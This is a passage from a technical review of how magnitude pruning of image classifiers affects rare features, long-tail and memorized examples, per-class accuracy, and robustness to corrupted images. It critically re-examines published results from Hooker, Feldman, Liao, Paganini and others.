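neurons that respond to it alone. With 100 features and 10,000 neurons, this is about 100 neurons per feature if all the features are equally frequent. At a frequency ratio of 0.1, the exponent is −100 and the guarantee falls to $10^{-196}$ of a neuron, which is no guarantee at all. A neuron may now mix as many as 95 or so features, compared with about one in the balanced case.

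Liao and colleagues conclude that imbalance leaves fewer neurons specialised in a single feature. But their formula gives only a lower bound on the number of these neurons, and the actual number doesn't have to fall when the bound does. The bound is also the same for every feature in the dataset, so it can't show that rare features get fewer specialised neurons than common ones.

Their simulations partly fill this gap. They generated data from the model, raised the frequency of the rare feature from 0.1 to 1, and repeated each setting 100 times. As the frequency rose, the number of neurons clearly aligned with the rare feature increased steadily, and so did the alignment of the best-aligned neuron. However, alignment is the angle between a neuron and a feature, which doesn't depend on the neuron's length. The simulations therefore support the claim about specialisation but don't test the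 claim about size, which is the one that matters for magnitude pruning.

### Temporary and permanent pruning

Theorem 3.2 covers training with pruning. At each step, the algorithm computes the features and the loss without the smallest neurons, then puts them back and updates every neuron. Liao and colleagues adapted this algorithm from earlier work, including the method of Jiang and colleagues. For the theory, they changed it so that both versions of an input pass through the pruned network and pruning removes whole neurons.

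If the smallest neurons encode the rare feature, leaving them out makes matching inputs with that feature look less alike to the network. The loss on these inputs rises, so they influence the update more, and the update strengthens the rare feature. In the theorem, the extra growth per step is of order $1/d$ for the rare feature and at most of order $1/d^2$ for the others, because an input with the rare feature is unlikely to also contain any particular other feature. By the end of training, the rare feature's coefficient lies between $\tau/\Xi$ and $\tau$, the range that only the most common feature had before. In the example, the coefficient's upper limit rises from $0.1\tau$ to $\tau$, and the guaranteed number of specialised neurons returns to about 100.

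Pruning strengthens rare features here, rather than destroying them, because training continues after each removal. Removing small neurons raises the loss on rare inputs, and later updates correct this by restoring the neurons slightly larger each time, until they are no longer among the smallest. If pruning happens once, after training, no updates follow to restore the neurons, so the loss stays high. Gradual pruning falls in between, since the surviving weights can adjust but the deleted ones usually don't return.

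The same reasoning suggests that an encoder trained with temporary pruning should lose less accuracy on rare classes when it is later pruned permanently. Jiang and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing the dense and pruned encoders from the same training run. On long-tail CIFAR-100, the pruned encoder's accuracy quickly fell below the dense encoder's above 70% sparsity. They reported only overall accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether rare classes lost more than common ones.

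Liao and colleagues compared contrastive learning with and without temporary pruning on real images, again using linear probes. The imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the most common 20% of classes and the rarest 20%.

| Dataset | Imbalance | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
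|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.93% | 91.52% | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.25% | 84.92% | 3.42 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 75.58% | 83.60% | 3.92 | 3.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.24% | 81.31% | 5.69 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 51.21% | 56.33% | 2.45 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 49.32% | 56.12% | 4.95 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.12% | 54.93% | 7.11 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.21% | 65.12% | 8.47 | 7.21 |

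At an imbalance of 100, the overall accuracies are close to those Jiang and colleagues reported five years earlier. On CIFAR-100 at that imbalance, pruning narrowed the gap by well over a third. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 7 points but the gap hardly moved, so the common classes must have gained about as much as the rare ones. The CIFAR-100 results fit the theorem better, because it predicts a large benefit for the rare feature and almost none for the rest.

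The CIFAR-10 result doesn't refute the theorem, because a rare class is not the same as a rare feature. A rare class such as trucks may share wheels and windows with a common class such as cars, and a common class contains rare features of its own. But the result does mean we can't treat the improvement in overall accuracy as evidence for the mechanism.

Liao and colleagues also state two assumptions behind Theorem 3.2. The first is that pruning removes so few neurons that all of them are aligned with the rare feature. This is close to assuming the premise in question, and it is hard to reconcile with removing 90% of the weights, since most of what a network has learned about common features would then have to survive in the remaining tenth. The second is that the coefficients on all the other features are of similar size, whereas class sizes in long-tail CIFAR-100 decline smoothly from 500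 to 5. For such cases they sketch an extension in which the weakest feature grows until it matches the second weakest, then both grow until they match the third, and so on, but they leave out the detailed analysis.

The model also assumes that features differ only in how often they occur, but real features differ in strength too. A feature's growth in the first stage depends on the covariance between its values in matching inputs, so a feature that is a tenth as frequent as a common one but about three times as strong should grow roughly as fast. A rare but strong feature might therefore have large weights.

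### From whole neurons to single weights

Magnitude pruning usually removes single weights, and both theorems are about neurons. Whether the difference matters depends on whether features have neurons to themselves.

Suppose four inputs carry two perpendicular features, a common one along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a rare one along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). One neuron has a coefficient of 1 on the common feature, and another has a coefficient of 0.1 on the rare one. The first neuron's weights are then all 0.5, and the second's all have magnitude 0.05. Pruning the smaller half of the eight weights removes the second neuron, so the response to the rare feature falls from 0.1 to 0, while the response to the common feature doesn't change. In this example, pruning weights has the same effect as pruning neurons, and the rare feature is stored in small weights.

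Now suppose that a single neuron encodes both features with the same coefficients. Its weights are the sum of the two parts, (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45), none of which is small. The rare feature is present only as a difference of 0.1 between large weights. Removing the smaller half leaves (0.55, 0, 0.55, 0).

| | Response to common feature | Response to rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate neurons, dense | 1 | 0.1 |
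| Two separate neurons, pruned | 1 | 0 |
| One mixed neuron, dense | 1 | 0.1 |
| One mixed neuron, pruned | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the mixed neuron, pruning shifts the response by the same amount, 0.45, for both features. It strengthens the response to the rare feature so much that the neuron's output no longer distinguishes the two. This may do as much harm as deleting the rare feature, but it happens because pruning breaks up a combination of large weights, as in the earlier minimum-norm example.

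Imbalance makes mixed neurons more likely, according to the theorem's bounds. Liao and colleagues also show the alignments of 24 simulated neurons with nine features, five common and four rare. The seven specialised neurons they point out all respond to common features. One mixed neuron has alignments of 0.13 and 0.18 with two common features and 0.15 with a rare one. Their list of examples isn't complete, but the rare feature in this neuron is about as strong as the common ones, and a pruning rule that ranks neurons by length couldn't remove the rare feature separately.

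Like other arguments about the long tail, the theorems don't cover features that never occur in training. For such a feature, the growth term is zero and weight decay shrinks the coefficient, so pruning has nothing to remove. The mechanism could still matter for some OOD inputs, such as images full of textures that were rare in training.

### Looking for atypical images among the small weights

In *Unleashing Mask*, a paper on OOD detection, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) found some evidence against the idea that rare features are stored in small weights. They noticed that classifiers often detected OOD inputs better partway through training than at the end. On CIFAR-10, the images that the network learned only after about epoch 60 of 100 tended to look unusual, with unclear outlines or busy backgrounds. They suspected that memorising these images made the network overconfident on OOD inputs,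 so they tried to make it forget them.

The network learned unusual images late, which is consistent with the first stage of Liao and colleagues' analysis, where rare features grow slowly. This doesn't show that the images depend on small weights, because later updates can change weights of any size.

Zhu and colleagues looked for atypical images by removing some of a fully trained network's weights and checking which images it then misclassified. They removed either random weights or the smallest ones, and tried each method with a fixed share per layer and with a single share for the whole network. When they removed random weights, the misclassified images were mostly complex at one removal rate and mostly simple, with clear outlines and plain backgrounds, at another. When they removed the smallest weights, the misclassified images showed no particular pattern at any rate. Zhu and colleagues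 suggest that the size of a weight has no reliable relation to the patterns the network has learned.

If small weights stored the features of atypical images, removing them should have identified those images better than removing random weights did. But Zhu and colleagues judged the images by eye from a set of examples and didn't count or score them. Also, the smallest tenth of normally distributed weights accounts for only about 0.05% of the sum of squares, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Removing the smallest weights may therefore have changed the network too little to reveal a pattern.

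They also trained a forgetting mask, which selected the weights to keep so that the network's loss would rise to the level at which it misclassified atypical images. They compared it with an ordinary trained mask on DenseNet-101, an image classifier with about a hundred layers, at 50% sparsity. In nearly all the layers, neither mask favoured large or small weights. In the last layer, the ordinary mask tended to keep weights far from zero, while the forgetting mask tended to keep weights near zero. Forgetting in that layer therefore seems to have gone with discarding large weights, the opposite of what we would expect if rare features were stored in small ones. This is weak evidence about magnitude pruning, because many different masks could raise the loss by the same amount, and a network can forget an image without losing the particular weights that stored it.

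A more direct test would group a trained network's weights by size, remove one group at a time, and compare the harm to rare and common examples. If rare features are stored in small weights, the ratio of harm on rare examples to harm on common ones should be highest when the groups of smallest weights are removed. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison.

Forgetting the atypical images improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of in-distribution images and measured the share of OOD images it wrongly accepted. That share fell from 42.7% for the original network to 30.7% with the forgetting mask. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 78.5% to 72.2%, though the detector's AUROC also fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.6%. A mask trained without the forgetting objective brought no improvement. So even if pruning erases what a network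 learned from its rarest examples, this could make OOD inputs easier to detect.

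## The examples that compressed image classifiers forget

Pruning may change a network's answers mostly on rare examples even if small weights don't store rare features. In a 2019 study, revised in 2021, Hooker and colleagues recorded which classes and images pruning affected, regardless of which weights were responsible. Later work often cites the study as evidence that compressed networks forget rare examples.

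The researchers used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Networks trained from different random starting weights disagree on many images even without pruning, so the researchers trained 30 networks for each setting to separate this variation from the effect of pruning. They pruned gradually by magnitude, using Zhu and Gupta's method, and the removed weights kept receiving updates. For comparison, they quantized trained networks to 16 or 8 bits per weight.

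### Classes that lose more than the average

For each network and class, Hooker and colleagues subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They compared the results for the 30 dense networks with those for the 30 compressed ones using Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages. A class counted as significantly changed if a difference that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. The table gives the ImageNet results and the number of Pruning Identified Exemplars (PIEs), the images whose most common predicted label differs between the two sets of networks.

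| Networks | Accuracy | Classes significantly changed, of 1,000 | PIEs, of 50,000 images | Dense accuracy on the PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 | – |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 | – |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 26.21% |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 28.74% |
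| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 32.06% |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 39.81% |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, and Hooker and colleagues describe no correction for this. The 58 classes for 16-bit weights and the 68 at 30% sparsity are therefore close to what chance would give, but the 637 at 90% sparsity are far more. Some of these classes did better relative to the average and others did worse, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

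The count doesn't measure how much each class changed, because with 30 networks on each side even a small difference can be statistically significant. The test also doesn't match the stated hypothesis, which is that every class keeps the same *ratio* to overall accuracy, because it uses the *difference*. If overall accuracy falls from 80% to 72% and a class falls from 40% to 36%, both lose a tenth and the ratio stays the same. But the difference shrinks from 40 points to 36, so the test could count the class as having improved relative to overall accuracy.

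On CIFAR-10, at most two of the ten classes changed significantly at any sparsity, and at 70% sparsity none did. Hooker and colleagues suspect that even a heavily pruned network has enough weights for such a simple task.

### How many changed labels are noise?

An image can become a PIE when pruning changes the label that only a few networks give it. If 16 of 30 dense networks label a picture "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle", two switches are enough to make "paddle" the most common label. If all 30 label it "canoe", about half of them have to switch. The definition therefore tends to select images on which the dense networks already disagree, and dense accuracy on these images is bound to be low. For PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, dense accuracy was 39.81%, compared with 81.20% on the other images, so many of the changed labels must have been wrong before pruning.

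The result for 16-bit weights suggests that much of the PIE count is noise. Storing a weight in 16 bits usually changes it by less than 0.05%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Yet this produced 2,019 PIEs, more than removing 30% of the weights did. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each compression method, so the compressed and uncompressed networks also differed in their random starting weights. If each network has a 60% chance of answering "canoe" and a 40% chance of answering "paddle", two sets of 30 uncompressed networks will have different majority labels about a quarter of the time.

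If about 2,000 images would change label between any two sets of networks, the counts at 30% and 50% sparsity show little sign that pruning affects individual images. At 90% sparsity, there are about 3,100 more PIEs than with 16-bit weights. That difference is hard to explain by noise unless heavily pruned networks also vary much more from one training run to the next. The last column of the table fits this reading. At low sparsity, the PIEs are mostly images that the dense networks got wrong. Heavier pruning also changes labels on images that they more often got right.

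Comparing two sets of 30 dense networks would measure the noise directly, but the published tables don't include such a comparison. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), a study of compressed language models, recommends a similar check, testing each item across several random seeds to separate systematic changes from random ones. *Compress and Compare* (2024) describes an interactive tool that sorts images by how much their error rate changes between a dense model and a 99% compressed one, which makes a related audit easier. Unlike a PIE count, this ranking requires correct labels.

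### What people saw in the images

Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures, about half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which.

| Description | Share of PIEs | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, or too little information to tell | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects that could justify different labels | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
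| Abstract, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted, such as blurred or overlaid with text | 13.72% | 14.37% |

The two groups differ most in how often their images require a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. An image can require one even if the training set contains many crabs. Similarly, a picture of a desk with a computer, a mouse and a monitor has several defensible labels, though such pictures may be very common. Only the abstract images are clearly unusual depictions of their class, and they make up a small share of both groups. The volunteers also judged whether each object was typical of its class, the question closest to rarity, but the paper's list of percentages omits their answers.

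Pruning may do no harm when it changes a network's prediction for a mislabelled or ambiguous image. If the official label is "paddle" and the pruned networks switch to "canoe", measured accuracy falls even though both objects are in the picture.

### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA is better for testing whether rarity has an effect, because it labels every face with 40 attributes. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) compared errors by sex and age. Blond women make up about 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%.

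In the paper's most prominent result, the false-positive rate (the share of non-blond people whom the network classifies as blond) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. The paper links this to the scarcity of blond men, but false positives for men are errors on *non-blond* men, who are common in the data. Errors on blond men count toward the false-negative rate. The table shows both rates as accuracies, with changes calculated from the published figures.

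| Group | Dense accuracy | Accuracy at 95% sparsity | Points lost | Relative loss of accuracy | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 37.4% | 32.1% | 5.3 | 14.1% | 8.4% |
| Blond women | 80.9% | 73.2% | 7.7 | 9.5% | 40.3% |
| Non-blond men | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0.3 | 0.3% | 6.3% |

Pruning clearly harmed the recognition of blond hair, the less common label, but whether it harmed the rarest group most depends on the measure. Blond men, by far the rarest group, lost the largest share of their accuracy, but blond women lost more percentage points. Non-blond men had the largest relative rise in errors because the dense networks made so few errors on them.

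The paper also ranks images by how far the two sets of networks disagree. It measures this distance by adding up, across the labels, the differences in the number of networks that choose each one. If 20 of 30 dense networks and 16 of 30 pruned ones answer "blond", the distance is 4 for "blond" plus 4 for "not blond", or 8, even though the majority label hasn't changed. Rare attributes were over-represented among the images with large distances. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that pruning affects rare kinds of example more, but it doesn't separate rarity from difficulty. Hats, for instance, are fairly rare in CelebA, and they also hide the hair that the network has to classify.

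The number of PIEs reported for CelebA is less reliable. Hooker and colleagues count 3,229 at 90% sparsity, or 16.17% of the test images by their figures, and 8,754 at 99% sparsity, which would be about 44%. There are only two possible labels, so on every PIE the majority of either the dense or the pruned networks must be wrong. The dense and pruned networks have average error rates of 5.3% and 9.0%, so this can happen on at most about 29% of the images. The counts must therefore include images from outside the test set or contain a mistake.

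### Why a network might need to memorize rare examples

Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's spare capacity helps it learn features for atypical or OOD inputs, so removing weights reduces accuracy on those inputs first. The theory behind this long-tail explanation comes from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He defines the memorization of a training example as the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If these probabilities are 90% and 20%, the memorization score is 0.7.

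Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of a certain species photographed in flight. In a long-tailed dataset, many subpopulations have just one training example each. Some are common enough to probably appear in the test set, and others are so rare that learning them has almost no value. A single example isn't enough to determine which kind it came from. To benefit from the useful examples, a learning algorithm must therefore memorize the useless ones as well, including some that are mislabelled.

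His main theorem puts a price on failing to do this. In its simplest form, with correct labels,

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples not fitted})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Here $\tau_1$ is about 0.47 divided by the number of examples, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally likely classes, an algorithm that doesn't fit such examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

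Feldman treats compression as a limit on how much a network can memorize. To see who bears the cost, he caps every memorization score at 0.5 and compares three problems with ten classes:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

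If the first two rows describe two groups in the same dataset, the cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. The third row has as many examples as the first, but its accuracy falls about twice as much because the examples are more varied. So even in the theory, a group can lose more accuracy without being smaller.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that pruning imposes such a cap. On UTKFace, networks pruned to 7.5% of their weights still fitted 95% of the smallest group's training images when training required them to, so heavy pruning doesn't necessarily prevent memorization. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results on the need to memorize apply to typical datasets.

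Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on dense networks. They trained 2,000 ImageNet networks on random 70% subsets of the data, because retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. For each example, they estimated a memorization score by comparing the roughly 1,400 networks that had seen it with the roughly 600 that had not. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. By eye, the memorized images looked like a mixture of atypical images and outliers or mislabelled ones.

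They used the same networks to estimate each training image's influence on each test image. For 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, at least one strongly memorized training image from the same class raised accuracy on that image by 15 percentage points or more. Of these test images, 1,298 had only one such training image. The training and test images in each pair usually looked alike.

The long-tail reading could be tested directly. If pruning erases memorized examples, the 1,462 test images that depend on them should become PIEs unusually often. Neither paper compares these images with the list of PIEs. Even if all 1,462 were PIEs at 90% sparsity, they would make up only 28% of the PIEs at that level, though more test images would count as dependent on memorized examples if the threshold for influence were lower.

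A variant of the memorization estimator retrained only the last layer and kept the earlier ones, which had already learned from the whole dataset. It failed completely to detect memorized examples. Most of the memorization therefore seems to happen in the earlier layers, so pruning only the last layer would be a poor test of the theory.

### Rare or just difficult?

Rare and mislabelled examples are hard to distinguish by a network's output. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built versions of the CIFAR datasets in which 20% of the training images were atypical and another 20% had random labels. After ordinary training, networks gave similarly low probabilities to the assigned labels of both groups. Adding altered copies of the lowest-probability images to the training, such as flipped or cropped versions, separated the groups by helping the network learn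 the atypical images much more than the mislabelled ones. The same treatment could show how many PIEs are rare and how many are just noise, though D'souza and colleagues did not study pruning.

Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, used regression to try to separate the effects of a class's rarity and its difficulty. She trained and pruned small image classifiers on eight datasets, with several pruning methods, and analysed 120,906 models. The regression predicts a class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before pruning, its share of the training data, the sparsity and other variables. Among classes with the same accuracy before pruning, under-represented classes had lower accuracy afterwards. So did classes whose images had higher pixel entropy, a measure of how varied the brightness values are.

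This is evidence that rarity matters beyond the dense network's accuracy, but the evidence has weaknesses. The analysis covers almost a million class results, so even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. Several of the datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, have classes of equal size, so they can't provide evidence about imbalance. Pixel entropy is also a crude measure of difficulty, since a photograph of grass has varied pixels but may be easy to recognise.

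Paganini's study of handwritten digits shows how a group average can hide harm to individuals. She pruned a small network to about 98.6% sparsity, which lowered its accuracy from about 97% to 78%. Three groups of writers lost similar amounts of accuracy on average, but for one writer it fell from 100% to 47.7%. Writers whose digits were more tilted tended to lose more.

In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) used datasets with equal class sizes, which removes class size as a source of rarity. For each class, they subtracted overall accuracy from recall (the accuracy within that class) and divided the result by overall accuracy. If overall accuracy is 80% and a class has a recall of 70%, its score is −0.125. If pruning lowers these to 60% and 50%, the score becomes −0.167, a third larger in size, even though the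 class is still 10 percentage points below overall accuracy.

They then fitted a slope relating the scores after pruning to those before. A slope above 1 means classes above and below the average moved further apart in relative terms. They pruned 30 ResNet-56 networks for CIFAR-10 by magnitude, fine-tuned them, and found the following average slopes.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
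| 50% | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| 75% | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.06 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 1.24 |
| 98% | 78.7% | 1.79 |

Heavy pruning increased the relative gaps and moderate pruning reduced them. Since all the classes had the same number of images, class size can't explain either result. Rarity within a class still could, because a class of 5,000 cats may include very few hairless ones. Part of the slope at high sparsity comes from dividing by a lower overall accuracy. Good and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because random pruning lowered accuracy far more and never gave a slope above 1. But after random pruning, the classes' scores were almost unrelated to their scores before pruning, so random pruning seems to have caused a different kind of damage.

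The smaller gaps after moderate pruning may come from the extra training. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, repeatedly pruned and retrained a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10, then ran the same training schedule without removing any weights. As long as the pruned network kept more than 1% of its weights, its test error was indistinguishable from that of the unpruned network.

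Jin and colleagues also examined which training examples pruning affects most. They ranked the examples by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer early in training, and called those with the largest distances influential because they can cause large changes to the weights. At the sparsity with the best test accuracy, pruning and retraining lowered the training loss, most of all on the influential examples. The average change on the top fifth was 3.5 to 71 times the change on the rest, depending on the network and dataset. At some higher sparsities, such as 99.08% for VGG-16, the loss rose most on influential examples, but the pruned network still had better test accuracy than the dense one.

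They suspected that some influential examples had wrong or ambiguous labels, and that failing to fit them was useful. They tested this by giving a random share of the training images wrong labels. For VGG-16, pruning to the best sparsity improved test accuracy by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6 points when 60% were. The pruned network had largely stopped fitting the wrong labels. Its training loss was 1.38 to 2.97 higher on mislabelled images than on the others, compared with a difference of only 0.03 to 0.13 for the dense network.

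Pruning therefore seems to change a network's predictions most on hard examples, and those predictions can get better or worse. Rare examples are often hard, which would explain why they appear among the affected images, but of these studies only Paganini's, which uses a regression, estimates an effect of rarity separately from the dense network's accuracy.

### From the long tail to unfamiliar inputs

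PIEs come from the same test sets as the other images, so they are in-distribution even if they look unusual. Feldman's theory, like the other long-tail arguments, doesn't cover kinds of input that never occur in training, because a network has no examples of them to memorize. In his model, these unseen subpopulations account for the error that no learner can avoid, even without compression.

A possible exception is an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features. A network that has memorized one picture of a rare hat and one of a rare dog breed might be better at recognizing a dog of that breed wearing that hat. Pruning that erased those memories could lower accuracy on such OOD images.

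The volunteers' answers are also evidence against using PIEs as a guide to distribution shift. Corrupted pictures were slightly less common among PIEs than among other images, contrary to the paper's appendix. Yet the same kind of pruning made networks considerably less accurate on artificially corrupted photographs. The study's category of corrupted pictures was broad, including black-and-white and framed pictures, and most real blemishes are probably milder than artificial ones.

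PIEs could still help researchers study OOD inputs, because identifying them doesn't require correct labels. Researchers could measure how often the majority label changes between dense and pruned networks on ordinary photographs, satellite images and X-rays, then subtract how often it changes between two sets of dense networks. The subtraction would matter most for X-rays, because dense networks trained from different starting weights may already disagree on most of them.

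## Accuracy and detection under distribution shift: when pruning hurts and when it helps

Corrupted photographs keep their correct labels, so researchers can measure how pruning affects accuracy on them without first deciding which examples are rare or which weights store their features. In some experiments, pruning lowered accuracy much more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but in others the pruned networks were more accurate than the dense ones. The results differ mostly because the researchers trained the pruned networks differently and tested different kinds of shift.

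### Noise and the other corruptions

A drop in accuracy is hard to judge when the shifted images start from a lower accuracy than the ordinary ones. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) account for this by comparing a network's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy expected from its performance on ordinary ones. Across many networks, accuracy on a shifted test set tends to rise with accuracy on the ordinary one, roughly along a straight line. They fit this line on a probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. A pruned network is unusually fragile if it falls below the line, because it does worse on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

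Hooker and colleagues published accuracies for 12 types of corruption from ImageNet-C. The last column of the table gives each fall in accuracy on the probit scale, divided by the fall on clean images. We would expect a value of 1 if the line had a slope of 1.

| Images | Dense accuracy | Points lost, 70% sparsity | Points lost, 90% sparsity | Relative loss, 90% sparsity | Probit fall compared with clean, 90% sparsity |
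|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 1.7 | 4.1 | 5.3% | 1 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 4.3 | 16.9 | 40.1% | 3.7 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 3.9 | 13.0 | 29.7% | 2.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 3.4 | 12.6 | 27.6% | 2.6 |
| Pixelation | 57.3% | 2.4 | 6.0 | 10.5% | 1.2 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 1.8 | 5.9 | 10.4% | 1.2 |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 14.5% | 1.1 |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7.7% | 1.2 |
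| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 2.3 | 5.1 | 10.2% | 1.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 57.1% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 7.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 1.0 | 4.3 | 10.1% | 0.9 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.9% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.8% | 0.8 |

(The paper's main text attributes the 40% loss to shot noise, but its appendix gives that figure for impulse noise.)

Pruning reduced the network's accuracy by a larger percentage on every type of corrupted image than on clean images. But for the nine corruptions other than noise, the fall on the probit scale was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the fall on clean images, so their larger relative losses mostly reflect lower starting accuracies. The true slope of the line may differ between corruptions, so a ratio of 1.2 or 0.8 doesn't establish that pruning did extra harm or protected the network. The ratios for the three kinds of noise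 are much too far from 1 to be explained by such differences in slope. They also fit the one-layer formula, in which independent noise always increases the shift that pruning causes.

The extra harm from pruning on noisy images grew steeply with sparsity. At 70% sparsity, pruning lowered the network's accuracy by 2.7 points more on images with impulse noise than on clean images. At 90%, the difference was 12.9 points.

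ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, gives some evidence of extra harm beyond noise. The dense networks' ordinary accuracy on it was too low to fall far. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring, has more room to fall. At 90% sparsity, it fell from 7.56% to 4.47% on ImageNet-A, a loss of 3.1 points, and from 93.25% to 91.10% on the clean test set, a loss of 2.2 points. On the probit scale, the fall on ImageNet-A was about 1.8 times as large as the fall on the clean test set. At 50% sparsity, the losses were 1.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.4 points on the clean test set.

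### How much pruning a network tolerates

Liebenwein and colleagues fixed the acceptable loss of accuracy and looked for the highest sparsity that stays within it. They call this sparsity the prune potential. For a network with weights $\theta$ and a test distribution $D$,

$$P(\theta, D) = \text{highest sparsity at which } \text{error}_{\text{pruned}}(D) - \text{error}_{\text{dense}}(D) \le 0.5 \text{ points}$$

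The table shows the prune potential after repeated rounds of pruning and retraining, both for removing single weights by magnitude and for removing whole filters. The figures for corrupted images are averages over all corruption types at severity level 3 of 5.

| Network | Training data | Weights, ordinary images | Weights, corrupted images | Filters, ordinary images | Filters, corrupted images |
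|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The prune potential was lower on corrupted images in every case, but by very different amounts. VGG16 and the wide network WRN16-8 tolerated the same amount of weight pruning on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones VGG16's potential fell by 17 points and WRN16-8's by only 2. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between corruptions. For ResNet20, the potential was almost zero under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, the same three kinds of noise that stood out on ImageNet. Its accuracy curve under JPEG compression, however, closely followed the one for ordinary images.

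A small difference in accuracy can cause a large fall in prune potential. Suppose that at 85% sparsity the error has risen by 0.4 points on ordinary images and 0.6 points on corrupted ones, so the network passes the test on ordinary images but fails it on corrupted ones. If the error rises slowly with sparsity, the highest sparsity that passes on corrupted images could be 70%. The prune potential would then be at least 15 points lower on corrupted images, even though the rises in error at 85% sparsity differ by only 0.2 points.

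Liebenwein and colleagues also measured how much more pruning raised error on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. (They call an individual network's extra error on corrupted images its "excess error", which is not the excess loss defined earlier.) For ResNet20, this difference exceeded 2 points with weight pruning and 3 points with filter pruning. It tended to increase with sparsity and varied more between runs at high sparsity. So pruning also reduced accuracy more on corrupted images in absolute terms, but the effect was far less dramatic than the prune potentials suggest.

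### Closer to the parent, but less robust

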